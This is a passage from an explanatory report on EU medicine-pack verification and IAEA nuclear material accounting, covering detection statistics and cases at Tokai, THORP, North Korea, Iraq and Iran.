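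Hospitals complain instead about the staff time it takes to scan each of the many packs they handle. They are allowed to scan packs before giving them to patients, but a scan cannot be reversed after ten days, which makes it harder to lend the medicine to another hospital. *The impact of global falsified medicines regulation on healthcare stakeholders*, a systematic review, includes several studies that identify this problem. A single code for a whole shipment would save time. Commission guidance already allows for such codes, but EMVO told regulators in 2023 that they were not a priority.

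### Why the Commission reached no final conclusion

The Commission had to report on the system's effects within five years of its launch. In July 2024 it decided that a final judgement was not yet possible and gave five reasons:

- many pharmacies were not connected;
- some connected pharmacies were not using the system effectively;
- some national systems produced too many false alerts;
- the industry bodies in charge had disagreed about how to use the data;
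- countries had no standard way to confirm a falsification and no central file of cases.

The first reason is odd, because the report's table shows only six unconnected pharmacies. The remaining gap was mostly in hospitals. The second and third reasons have become less serious since 2024. Greece and Italy, which were outside the system when the Commission reported, have since joined or begun to join.

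The lack of comparable case counts is harder to fix, because nobody can now collect a proper baseline. EMA recorded 30 potential falsifications between 2011 and 2016, about five a year, compared with roughly two confirmed ones a year after 2019. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that falsifications became rarer, because the earlier count includes suspicions that may never have been confirmed.

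So few confirmed cases could mean that the system deters criminals, that fakes were always rare in legal pharmacies, or that the system misses them. The European Commission partly favours the first explanation, saying that the measures make falsification more expensive and keep illegal products out of the legal chain. This is plausible because a forger now needs a valid, unused number for each pack, but without a baseline the Commission cannot show how many forgers gave up.

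The consultants' survey is better evidence that fakes were already rare. Every national regulator that answered thought its supply chain had been safe before the directive, and so did wholesalers and pharmacists. These groups were partly judging their own work, and regulators had not monitored falsifications consistently. But regulators also had a reason to say the supply chain had been unsafe, because the new system gave them more powers.

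Poor detection is certainly part of the explanation, but probably not the main one for large-scale fraud. If pharmacies skipped 26% of packs at random, the chance of five fake packs all escaping a scan would be 0.26⁵, or about one in 800. A gang selling thousands of fakes through ordinary pharmacies would almost certainly cause alerts, as the Ozempic gang did. But a corrupt pharmacist can choose not to scan, and a busy one can dismiss a real alert. Small frauds that use such pharmacies or poorly connected hospitals could go unnoticed for a long time. Laboratory tests on a random sample of dispensed packs would help show how often this happens.

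### Who controls the data

Under EU law, manufacturers and licence holders must set up the databases, and manufacturers must pay for them. Wholesalers and pharmacies can join the governing bodies for free. Each company owns the data it generates, and the database operators may not look at a company's records without its consent, except to investigate a possible falsification. The rules protect commercial secrets, such as how much of a rival's medicine a pharmacy sells.

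This arrangement slows decisions. Manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacists and parallel traders, who buy medicines in one EU country to sell in another, all have seats and often want different things. The European Commission found that their disagreements could block strategic decisions. It also blamed contracts with the two software suppliers, which did not guarantee quick changes. Industry and government interests sometimes overlap. Manufacturers told the Commission's consultants that they wanted the system to track packs along the whole supply chain, and some regulators agreed because this could help them manage shortages.

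For now, regulators need the industry's cooperation to use the data for monitoring shortages. In 2023 a group of national and EU officials called the system the most reliable source on what medicines were on their markets, unless a country had its own. But the law lets regulators use it only for supervision, investigating falsifications, reimbursement and studies of medicines' use and safety. EMA's *Minutes* (2025) record that the system would need dispensing data to be useful for monitoring shortages, and that EMVO's governing bodies would have to agree to share the data.

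Italy ran its own, different system for over 20 years. The state sold numbered stickers to manufacturers and had full access to the records, which it also used to manage reimbursement and shortages. Italian officials proposed a transition to the EU system lasting until 2033, though the deadline was February 2025. Queirós lists Italy as joining in 2026.

Regulators have had the most trouble with audit trails, the records of every operation on a pack's number and who performed it. The 2016 rules require database operators to give regulators these records immediately on request. Access matters most when a case crosses a border. If a German inspector finds a fake with a number copied from a pack that a French pharmacy dispensed, that pharmacy's name may be the best lead.

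EMVO told regulators in 2023 that it had never designed the system for access to another country's records, and that the changes would be highly complex. It planned a first step for spring 2024. In July 2024, the Commission reported that full cross-border trails were still not immediately available in practice. The European Commission returned to the subject in its *Questions and answers (version 22)* (2026), published in July. According to Chambers' *European Commission publishes version 22 of Q&A concerning safety features* (2026), under the new text every national regulator must get all audit-trail data on request, including the names and addresses of pharmacies and wholesalers abroad. The document clarifies existing duties without adding new ones, so the regulators' legal right to the records is now hard to dispute. They still depend on EMVO and the national operators to make the access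 work.

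## How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

A plant that dissolves used reactor fuel in acid cannot scan its plutonium the way a pharmacist scans a medicine pack. Its staff have to measure the plutonium in tanks and pipes, and every measurement has a small error. The other registries may be deceived by cheats such as drug wholesalers, but the IAEA has to consider a more powerful one, because the government that files the reports may itself be diverting the material.

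*An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, distinguishes domestic regulators from IAEA inspectors. Domestic regulators look for losses but do not assume that a plant would alter its accounts to hide one. IAEA inspectors have to allow for that possibility. They also have no control over the material, so they can only check the accounts and report what they find.

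### Who keeps the books and who checks them

Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and have signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities and requires the government to run a national accounting system. Plant operators supply the data for this system.

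An operator first divides its plant into material balance areas. It must be able to measure all nuclear material that enters or leaves each area and work out how much is inside. A fuel factory might have one area for uranium powder and another for finished fuel. Smaller areas make it easier to locate a loss, but they require more measurements.

When a plant ships a drum of uranium oxide to a fuel factory, it records the drum's weight and composition and keeps the weighing slip and laboratory result that support those figures. The factory measures the drum again on arrival. If the plant recorded 100 kg and the factory finds 95 kg, both figures stay in the accounts, along with the 5 kg difference.

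The government then sends the IAEA inventory change reports covering the shipment and the receipt. These are due within 30 days of the end of the month, so an entry may be two months old when it arrives. The IAEA matches shipments with receipts, including those that cross borders, and twice a year it asks governments to explain any that do not match. The American system for tracing medicines has no routine check like this, which is partly why Safe Chain's false papers lasted so long.

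*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014), a critique of the system, estimates that the annual physical inventory takes about a week at a large plant. Staff have to clean out the equipment, measure the material they find and resolve any anomalies. The government sends the IAEA the resulting balance within 30 days, with a list of every batch present.

Inspectors visit during the inventory or soon after. They compare the government's reports with the plant's ledgers, then check the material. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, they start by counting items and doing quick tests to find any that are missing or empty. With scales and radiation detectors, which have errors of 1–10%, they can detect that part of an item's contents is gone. To find smaller shortfalls, they send samples to a laboratory, where the error is typically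 0.1–1%.

They cannot measure everything, so they choose items at random. The IAEA calculates how many to check with this formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items in the store, β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and D is the number of items someone would have to empty to get the amount of concern. In a store of 1,000 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, someone who wants 8 kg has to empty four cans. Inspectors have to check 438 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four, or 160 for a 50% chance.

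The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a bad can when they test it. If someone has taken a little from each of hundreds of cans, a sample will almost certainly include some of them, but a quick test may miss such a small shortfall. Inspectors therefore test some of the sampled cans with precise methods and the rest with quick ones.

### Fuel assemblies and plutonium in solution

At most reactors, the uranium stays inside fuel assemblies, which are bundles of sealed metal rods. Inspectors can count the assemblies, so material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero.

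Counting fuel assemblies does not establish what is inside them. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010), a paper on a possible new monitoring method, notes that inspectors treat each assembly as holding a fixed, known amount of nuclear material. But some of the uranium turns into plutonium while the reactor runs, and the operator has to calculate how much from records such as the reactor's heat output. Inspectors can recognise used fuel in a cooling pond by its blue glow, but the glow does not show how much plutonium the fuel contains.

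Reprocessing plants chop up used fuel, dissolve it and separate the plutonium. Here the operator has to strike a balance from measurements:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 560 kg at the end. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 560 = 40 kg. If the result were negative, the plant would appear to have gained plutonium.

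Perhaps none of the 40 kg is missing. *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards* (Pillay, 1989), a Los Alamos training manual, gives several innocent explanations: instruments have errors, waste is hard to measure, and material builds up in pipes and ducts that nobody can reach until the next clean-out.

The operator, the government and the IAEA each judge whether 40 kg is suspicious by comparing it with the standard error of MUF, which combines the errors in all the measurements behind the equation. If nothing is missing, MUF should be within two standard errors of zero about 95% of the time.

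A government that diverted plutonium would have to either keep the missing plutonium on its records or record the smaller amount. If it kept the plutonium on its records, inspectors could discover the discrepancy by measuring the containers. If it recorded the smaller amount, the loss would appear as material unaccounted for (MUF), and the government would have to hope that measurement error could explain it. According to the IAEA's glossary, detection is unlikely in the second case if the measurements are poor or the plant handles very large amounts.

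Inspectors also calculate material unaccounted for (MUF) from their own measurements. They check the operator's entries for waste and other losses too, because the operator could adjust these to bring MUF closer to zero.

### How much matters, and how soon

The IAEA measures diversion in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For enriched uranium, the agency counts the uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, and 75 kg in low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment for use in a bomb.

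The agency also sets timeliness goals for detecting an abrupt diversion, based on how long a country might need to turn the material into bomb components. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) lists these goals as one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA may allow more time in countries where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material.

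Cochran thinks these standards are too lax. He argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large. He also points out that the one-month goal is longer than the one to three weeks the IAEA itself allows for converting plutonium compounds into bomb components. He thinks even a month would be too short for diplomacy to stop a determined government. If so, more frequent inspections would not solve the problem, and it would be safer for fewer countries to separate plutonium.

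An advisory group proposed the original numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis. They were never legal requirements.

### What a large plant could lose without an alarm

The IAEA's glossary gives 1% as the expected standard error of a plutonium balance at a reprocessing plant. For a hypothetical plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the amount in 800 tonnes of used fuel, 1% is 80 kg.

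Inspectors have to decide how large a MUF should raise an alarm. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year when nothing is missing, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors, or 132 kg. But if exactly 132 kg were missing, measurement error would push MUF below the threshold half the time. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above the threshold:

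(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = 263 kg

That is 3.3 standard errors, or about 33 significant quantities. If 8 kg were missing, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, hardly more than the 5% chance when nothing is missing.

A lower threshold would catch smaller losses but raise more false alarms. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or switch off the detection system, much as some European pharmacists stopped scanning packs. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm rate even lower, at around 1%. At that rate, a loss would have to reach about 318 kg to have a 95% chance of being detected.

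The problem is much smaller at small plants. The table shows the most material a plant could process in a year with the loss of one significant quantity still detectable with 95% probability. It assumes the IAEA's expected errors and a 5% false-alarm rate. The uranium figures are for low-enriched uranium.

| Type of plant | Expected standard error | Largest annual throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | About 11,400 kg of uranium-235 |
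| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | About 7,600 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | About 490 kg of plutonium |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | About 240 kg of plutonium |

### What monthly balances improve

If the imaginary plant struck a balance every month instead of every year, it would process about 667 kg between balances, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg. By the same calculation, inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 22 kg, or nearly three significant quantities, within a single month. Testing twelve times a year creates more chances of a false alarm, so keeping the annual false-alarm rate at 5% would raise the detectable loss to about 29 kg. That is still far less than the 263 kg for a yearly balance, and the alarm would come much sooner.

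The improvement at a real plant would probably be smaller, because each balance also includes the error in measuring the plutonium still inside the plant. Shortening the period does not reduce that error.

Monthly balances are much less helpful if someone takes a little material at a time. Inspectors then have to add up the results over the year, and how much that helps depends on whether the measurement errors cancel. Random errors partly cancel, because a scale that reads slightly high in March may read slightly low in April. But if a badly calibrated tank gauge reads 1% low all year, the twelve monthly errors add up.

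| How the 1% monthly error behaves | Standard error over the year | Loss detectable with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely random from month to month | 23 kg | 76 kg |
| Partly random (0.8%) and partly persistent (0.6%) | 51 kg | 169 kg |
| Entirely persistent | 80 kg | 263 kg |

A real plant is probably closer to the bottom row than the top one, because the IAEA's 1% applies to a balance over a whole period, usually a year, and most of the random error should already have cancelled out over that time.

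Burr and colleagues describe frequent accounting as valuable but "not a panacea". They find it much better than an annual test at detecting an abrupt loss and slightly worse at detecting a slow one. Someone diverting material could spread the loss over two years, making each annual test less likely to detect it.

It is also hard to take inventories often. Kuperman and colleagues cite a 1990 calculation by the physicist Marvin Miller that weekly inventories could detect the abrupt loss of one significant quantity. But if each inventory took a week, the plant would never run. Near-real-time accountancy instead measures or estimates the plutonium while the plant is working, although the estimates are usually less accurate than measurements after a clean-out.

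### Would better instruments solve the problem?

The IAEA set its expected errors for whole balances, including the 1% figure, in the 1970s and has not revised them, according to its *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). The newer target values apply to individual measurements, such as weighing a drum or analysing one sample, and give random and persistent errors separately. Experts derive them from a database of more than 30 years of paired measurements by operators and inspectors. Plants do not have to meet them, but an ordinary plant laboratory should be able to under normal conditions.

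These targets cannot simply replace the 1%, because a plant's balance combines many measurements with estimates of waste and of material stuck in the equipment. Accurate laboratory measurements will not help much if several kilograms are in a duct that nobody has cleaned.

The IAEA expected a measurement error of 1% in both 1990 and 2001. Kuperman and colleagues infer that there was no progress in reducing the error, but this is weak evidence because the agency has left the figure unchanged regardless of what plants achieve. A modern plant may well do better than 1%.

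The imaginary plant would need a standard error of about 0.03% to detect the loss of 8 kg in a year. Even with an error of 0.1%, the best that Nuclear Engineering International gives for analysing a single sample, the smallest detectable loss would be 26 kg, or more than three significant quantities.

### Seals, cameras and surprise visits

Because the accounts leave so much uncertainty, the IAEA also monitors the material between inventories. If inspectors measure a can of plutonium and seal it, they may not need to measure it again a year later. Some seals are wire or fibre-optic loops that inspectors examine for damage, while others contain a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening. Operators sometimes break a seal by accident or in an emergency, so a broken seal does not prove diversion. Inspectors then measure the contents to determine whether any material is missing.

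Cameras and radiation detectors cover periods when no inspector is present, and some send their data directly to the IAEA. At certain reactors, detectors count each bundle of used fuel as it leaves the core. At some reprocessing plants, cameras watch the storage pool and the transfer of fuel to the machines that chop it up. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that cameras and seals cannot cover much of a reprocessing plant because it has so many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks. This is a serious limitation because plutonium is hardest to measure in this equipment. Inspectors also compare the building with the operator's design information, a check that may reveal an undeclared pipe.

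A government could borrow material from one plant to fill a gap at another during an inspection. To prevent this, the IAEA can inspect both plants at once or arrive at short notice on a random date. Some fuel factories send figures for receipts, production and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, often daily, so the operator commits to its figures before it knows which ones inspectors will check. The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of ordinary inspections at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week elsewhere, but it may make some visits without notice.

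Environmental sampling can reveal work that is missing from the accounts. Inspectors wipe surfaces with very clean cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse the microscopic particles the cloths pick up. If an enrichment plant has declared only low-enriched uranium, particles of highly enriched uranium would be hard to explain. Cochran quotes Miller as saying that confidence in detecting secret production of highly enriched uranium at declared plants had "improved dramatically" since sampling began in 1995. At the time, though, inspectors still could not detect when a plant made more low-enriched uranium than it declared.

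### The Additional Protocol

Inspecting a country's declared plants does little to reveal a secret one. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. A government that accepts it must report activities such as research related to the nuclear fuel cycle and exports of certain equipment. Inspectors may visit places outside the declared plants to resolve questions and take samples. They usually give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the same site.

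The IAEA is not allowed to use these powers to check everything a government has reported, and governments can restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets or information that could help others build weapons. Secrecy can hamper ordinary inspections too. In 2004 inspectors at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant found large parts of it behind walls and coverings, and the IAEA had to negotiate access with Brazil.

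The IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use only if the country has both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol. According to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, the agency reached this conclusion for 72 countries in the early 2020s. For 105 others, it concluded only that the declared material was in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating 60 of them and the other 45 had no protocol in force.

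The IAEA's conclusions are even narrower for countries outside these arrangements. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the conclusions for India, Israel and Pakistan covered only the material, facilities and other items under safeguards. The conclusions for China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States covered material in selected facilities.

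### The dispute over large plants

Kuperman and colleagues argue that the IAEA cannot meet its own goals at large plants that handle plutonium in bulk. For an 800-tonne reprocessing plant, they put the smallest detectable loss at 246 kg, close to the 263 kg calculated above. The agency's advisers had recommended a 90–95% chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity. When the IAEA found it could not achieve this, it adopted a looser "accountancy verification goal" based on what the instruments of the time could detect. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency loosened the standard instead of requiring the system to meet it.

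Burr and colleagues, one of whom worked at the IAEA, write that large plants typically cannot reach a 95% probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity over a year. People disagree about how much this matters, but nobody seriously disputes the arithmetic.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) calls accountancy the fundamental measure, with containment and surveillance as "important complementary measures". A government that hid a loss in MUF would still have to get the plutonium past the cameras and detectors and process it somewhere without inspectors finding out. This is a good reason not to treat 263 kg as an amount a government could take without being caught.

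The chance that the other layers would catch a diversion is much harder to estimate. Burr and colleagues call the detection probability of measures such as smart cameras and remote radiation detectors "difficult to quantify". Neither the IAEA nor its critics can therefore easily show whether the whole system has a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg.

The IAEA can also substitute one layer for another. Once it concludes that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it may reduce its checks at some declared plants, reasoning that the country would have nowhere to process diverted material. Forty-seven countries had such arrangements by 2010, according to Kuperman and colleagues, who support less predictable inspections and the search for secret plants but doubt that the IAEA can be confident of finding every one. They also note that a government could send the material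 to another country. They object most strongly to reducing other checks at large reprocessing plants, because inspectors would then have to rely more on accounts that could miss dozens of significant quantities.

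## What nuclear accounts have missed and what they have caught

The plutonium accounts of working plants have shown gaps of tens or hundreds of kilograms. In the best-documented cases there is no evidence that anyone took the plutonium, but operators and inspectors needed years to explain the gaps. Iraq and North Korea hid nuclear work from the IAEA, and inspectors discovered it mostly through samples, intelligence and wider access rather than the accounts.

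### Plutonium stuck to the equipment at Tokai

In 1988 Japan opened a plant at Tokai that made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium powders. Some powder stuck to the insides of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium through built-in gloves. The books still listed this plutonium, but staff could not get it out to weigh it, so material unaccounted for (MUF) kept growing. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, puts it at about 69 kg by 1994, more than eight significant quantities. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, is a long-standing critic of the IAEA's methods.

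The plant's operator, PNC, noticed the problem early. With experts from Los Alamos, it built detectors to measure the powder through the glovebox walls, but the measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15%, or more than 10 kg if all 69 kg was in the boxes. The IAEA therefore could not rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing. It wanted PNC to cut the boxes open, remove the powder and have a laboratory analyse it.

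PNC resisted until an American campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The company then shut the plant and spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing gloveboxes. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg.

The clean-out strongly suggests that most of the plutonium had been in the gloveboxes all along. But 10 kg is still more than one significant quantity, and the answer came eight years after the plant opened, whereas the IAEA's goal for separated plutonium is one month. Kuperman and colleagues point out that inspectors in such cases risk a false alarm if they report a possible theft, and risk warning too late if they wait for proof. An accusation at Tokai in 1994 would probably have been wrong, but the IAEA had no way of knowing that.

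Another dispute at the site was about scrap from decades of fuel research, which contained 100–150 kg of plutonium according to press reports. Moisture and other impurities distorted the detectors' readings, so errors for the dirtiest scrap ranged from 10% to 50%, compared with the 4% the IAEA considered acceptable. Even a 10% error on 150 kg is 15 kg, so a loss would have to reach about 49 kg to have a 95% chance of being detected. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme to purify the scrap so that laboratories could analyse it properly. By 2005 Lyman could find almost no public information about the results.

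### The shortfall at the reprocessing plant

Tokai also has a reprocessing plant, which began operating in 1977. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that over the plant's lifetime, staff had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the incoming fuel was supposed to contain, a gap of nearly 3% of the total. The fuel's plutonium content was calculated, so some of the 206 kg may never have existed.

A few months later, Japan published a breakdown:

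| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Discarded in high-level liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed into americium-241 | 29 kg |
| Left in the metal cladding of the fuel | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

Lyman questions how Japan could be so precise, because plutonium in waste and cladding is very hard to measure. The americium figure is the easiest to believe. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of stored plutonium slowly falls even if nobody removes any. But to calculate this loss, Japan had to know the original mix of isotopes, which was also uncertain.

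The unexplained 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, but less than 1% of the plutonium the plant had handled. The IAEA expects an error of roughly that size at a reprocessing plant, so persistent measurement errors could account for all of it. Such errors could also hide a diversion of several kilograms, and after 25 years nobody could measure the fuel again.

In 2002 Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, reported an "unacceptable" amount of material unaccounted for at a French plutonium plant in Cadarache. The plant's operator blamed poor records of old material and differences between its measurements and the inspectors'. Euratom accepted the explanation about two years later.

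### The leak at THORP

Britain's THORP reprocessing plant, at Sellafield, lost far more plutonium than Tokai's fuel plant had, and its operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), took about eight months to notice. A pipe broke where it fed one of the plant's two accountancy tanks, in which staff measured the dissolved fuel. About 83 cubic metres of liquid containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium ran onto the floor of a sealed cell. The plutonium alone was nearly 24 significant quantities. The cell contained the liquid, and BNFL later recovered it.

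According to Lyman, the accounts provided the first warning that staff took seriously. In March 2005 the plant's safeguards department noticed an unusual difference between the plutonium expected in the incoming fuel and the amount measured in the tank. Staff confirmed the leak about a month later, and the public heard of it in May.

Several safety instruments were malfunctioning, but BNFL's own inquiry found that staff had also missed earlier chances to spot the leak from liquid samples and level readings in the cell, partly because of a belief that such a modern plant would not leak. Better instruments would not have helped much if staff had dismissed the readings from those too.

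Critics were especially interested in the accounting system because BNFL and Euratom officials had said in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was "fully operational" at THORP. After the leak, BNFL wrote that the system was designed to provide overall balances, not to track material in anything closer to real time. Lyman concludes that the earlier claim was a bluff. A more charitable reading is that the system mainly covered plutonium that had already passed through the accountancy tanks, and the leaked plutonium escaped before reaching them. Either way, Euratom's inspectors had the operator's accounts, and the leak averaged about 21 kg a month, well above the 8 kg loss that they and the IAEA aimed to detect within a month.

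Stealing this liquid would have been much harder than losing it through a broken pipe, because it was intensely radioactive and behind thick shielding. The case is therefore weak evidence that someone could steal 190 kg from such a plant, but strong evidence that an operator's accounts can show a large, growing loss for months without anyone acting on it.

### North Korea's first declaration

Unlike the staff at Tokai and THORP, North Korea appeared to want to deceive inspectors. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but only brought its safeguards agreement into force in 1992. In May of that year it gave the IAEA its initial inventory, the list from which all later accounts start. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

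Inspectors took samples from the equipment, the plutonium and the waste. Laboratories can use the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 to estimate when someone separated a batch of plutonium. The chemical process removes the americium-241, and the plutonium-241 then decays into more of it, with a half-life of about 14 years. About 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, and about 13% after three years.

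The samples pointed to several operations between 1989 and 1991, whereas they would all have pointed to 1990 if North Korea's account had been true. The mix of isotopes in the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown to inspectors. North Korea had clearly separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but inspectors could not tell from the samples whether it had hidden a few grams or several kilograms.

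American satellite images then showed two places near the reactor that looked like concealed waste stores. Testing the waste might have settled how much plutonium North Korea had separated, so the IAEA demanded access in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision for some years, withdrew in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The IAEA never established how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992.

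Ordinary accounting would probably not have exposed the lie. The calculation of material unaccounted for (MUF) starts with the opening inventory, so if a government leaves 5 kg of plutonium out of its first declaration and keeps it somewhere else, every later balance can show nothing missing.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq went further and left a whole programme undeclared. It had a safeguards agreement from 1972, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre, south of Baghdad, and found no diversion. After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to disclose its nuclear work and gave the IAEA much wider access. In June, inspectors photographed trucks removing large pieces of equipment from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired into the air. In July, Iraq admitted that it had been trying to enrich uranium by several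 methods, including one that used huge electromagnets.

The inspectors had not been careless, but a material balance covers only declared areas. Iraq produced some of its uranium from its own phosphate ore and used undeclared material in the secret work, so none of this uranium was missing from a declared store. The books at Tuwaitha could therefore be correct, and even a perfect measurement of every declared item would have found nothing missing.

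Some of the secret research took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors did not visit. Before 1991 they normally went only to agreed points in declared plants. The IAEA could legally request special inspections elsewhere, but it needed a reason and a location. After the war, American intelligence gave inspectors places to look, based on satellite images and a defector's information.

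Iraq also planned to misuse material recorded in its nuclear accounts. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded fuel of its research reactors and build a bomb within months. Inspectors came about twice a year, so Iraq hoped to do much of the work between visits. Allied bombing stopped the project in January 1991, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel. They learned of the plan only in 1995, when a senior Iraqi official defected. The accounts had been correct because Iraq had not yet taken the uranium. If it had, inspectors would have discovered the diversion at their next visit, but that might have been too late.

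Iraq and North Korea were the main reasons for the Additional Protocol, which helps uncover secret sites. According to Lyman, the IAEA's own head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not ensure that every such site would be found.

### What the IAEA knows about Iran's uranium

In Iran, the IAEA had fairly good accounts of the enriched uranium and then lost the ability to check them. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board, estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60%, close to the level normally used in weapons. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 440.9 kg, and the agency estimated the rest partly from the plants' operating records.

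At 60%, that uranium would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235:

440.9 × 0.60 = 264.5 kg

The stockpile amounts to between ten and eleven significant quantities. The figure is still the best available, but it describes one day in June 2025. The IAEA wrote that it could not provide any information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile. Some of the uranium may be buried, some may have leaked from damaged cylinders, and Iran may have moved some.

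The IAEA had seen regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But the images do not show what the vehicles were carrying, and the United States and Israel had attacked Iran again at the end of February.

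The newest IAEA report, sent to member states on 13 November 2026, raises a separate concern about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the 2025 attacks. The bombing prevented an inspection planned for 13 June. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, Reuters reports. It also has no current count of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because in February 2021 it lost access to the workshops that make them. Even recovering the entire old stockpile would therefore not establish that Iran had no other enrichment plant.

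Iran has declared 22 facilities, and the IAEA assesses that 13 of them were undamaged in June 2025. Inspectors visited some of the undamaged facilities later that year. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant in the quarter before the November 2026 board meeting.

Iran argues that inspections cannot return to normal while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites again. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Iran says it is also concerned about whether what inspectors learn will stay confidential, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and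 say that no technical obstacle prevents inspections.

Iran's concern about secrecy is a more plausible explanation for the refusal than danger alone. Iran let inspectors into Bushehr in June 2026, a few months after attacks damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Bushehr's location is well known, but an accurate list of uranium stores could help an enemy choose targets. The IAEA needs the same list to rule out diversion. Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to report the material anyway, and the agency says that Iran cannot suspend the agreement.

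### Why monitoring is hard to restart

The IAEA says it lost "continuity of knowledge" in Iran. Once seals and cameras no longer cover a store, the recorded weight of a uranium cylinder may not match what is in it, and inspectors have to establish the inventory again.

In Iran, the government would first have to report what happened to each store. Inspectors would then look for the cylinders, check any surviving seals, and weigh and sample the contents. This is difficult in a collapsed tunnel. The uranium is stored as uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture in the air, so a leaking cylinder may leave contaminated dust and rubble instead of material inspectors can weigh. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (November 2025) reported that reconstructing a full account of the stock would be long and difficult.

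The new inventory may also be inconclusive. Suppose inspectors eventually find 400 kg of the 60% uranium. The missing 41 kg would contain about 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly one significant quantity. It might be spread through the rubble or hidden in another building, and without records from the intervening period, inspectors could not tell which by measuring the 400 kg. Investigators would have a similar problem with chips missing from a cloud company's data centre, although chips are easier to count.

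Having lost continuity of knowledge, the IAEA cannot conclude that Iran has diverted nothing, but the loss is not evidence of diversion. The longer the gap lasts, the more possible explanations inspectors will have to check.

### Accounts, measurements and intelligence

These cases suggest that different methods are good at finding different kinds of problem:

| Case | What first exposed the problem | How long it took to resolve |
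|---|---|---|
| Tokai fuel plant | Accounts | Eight years after the plant opened, with up to 10 kg left |
| Tokai reprocessing plant | Accounts | 59 kg unexplained after 25 years |
| THORP | Accounts, after staff missed other signs | About nine months after the leak began |
| North Korea | Laboratory analysis of samples | Never |
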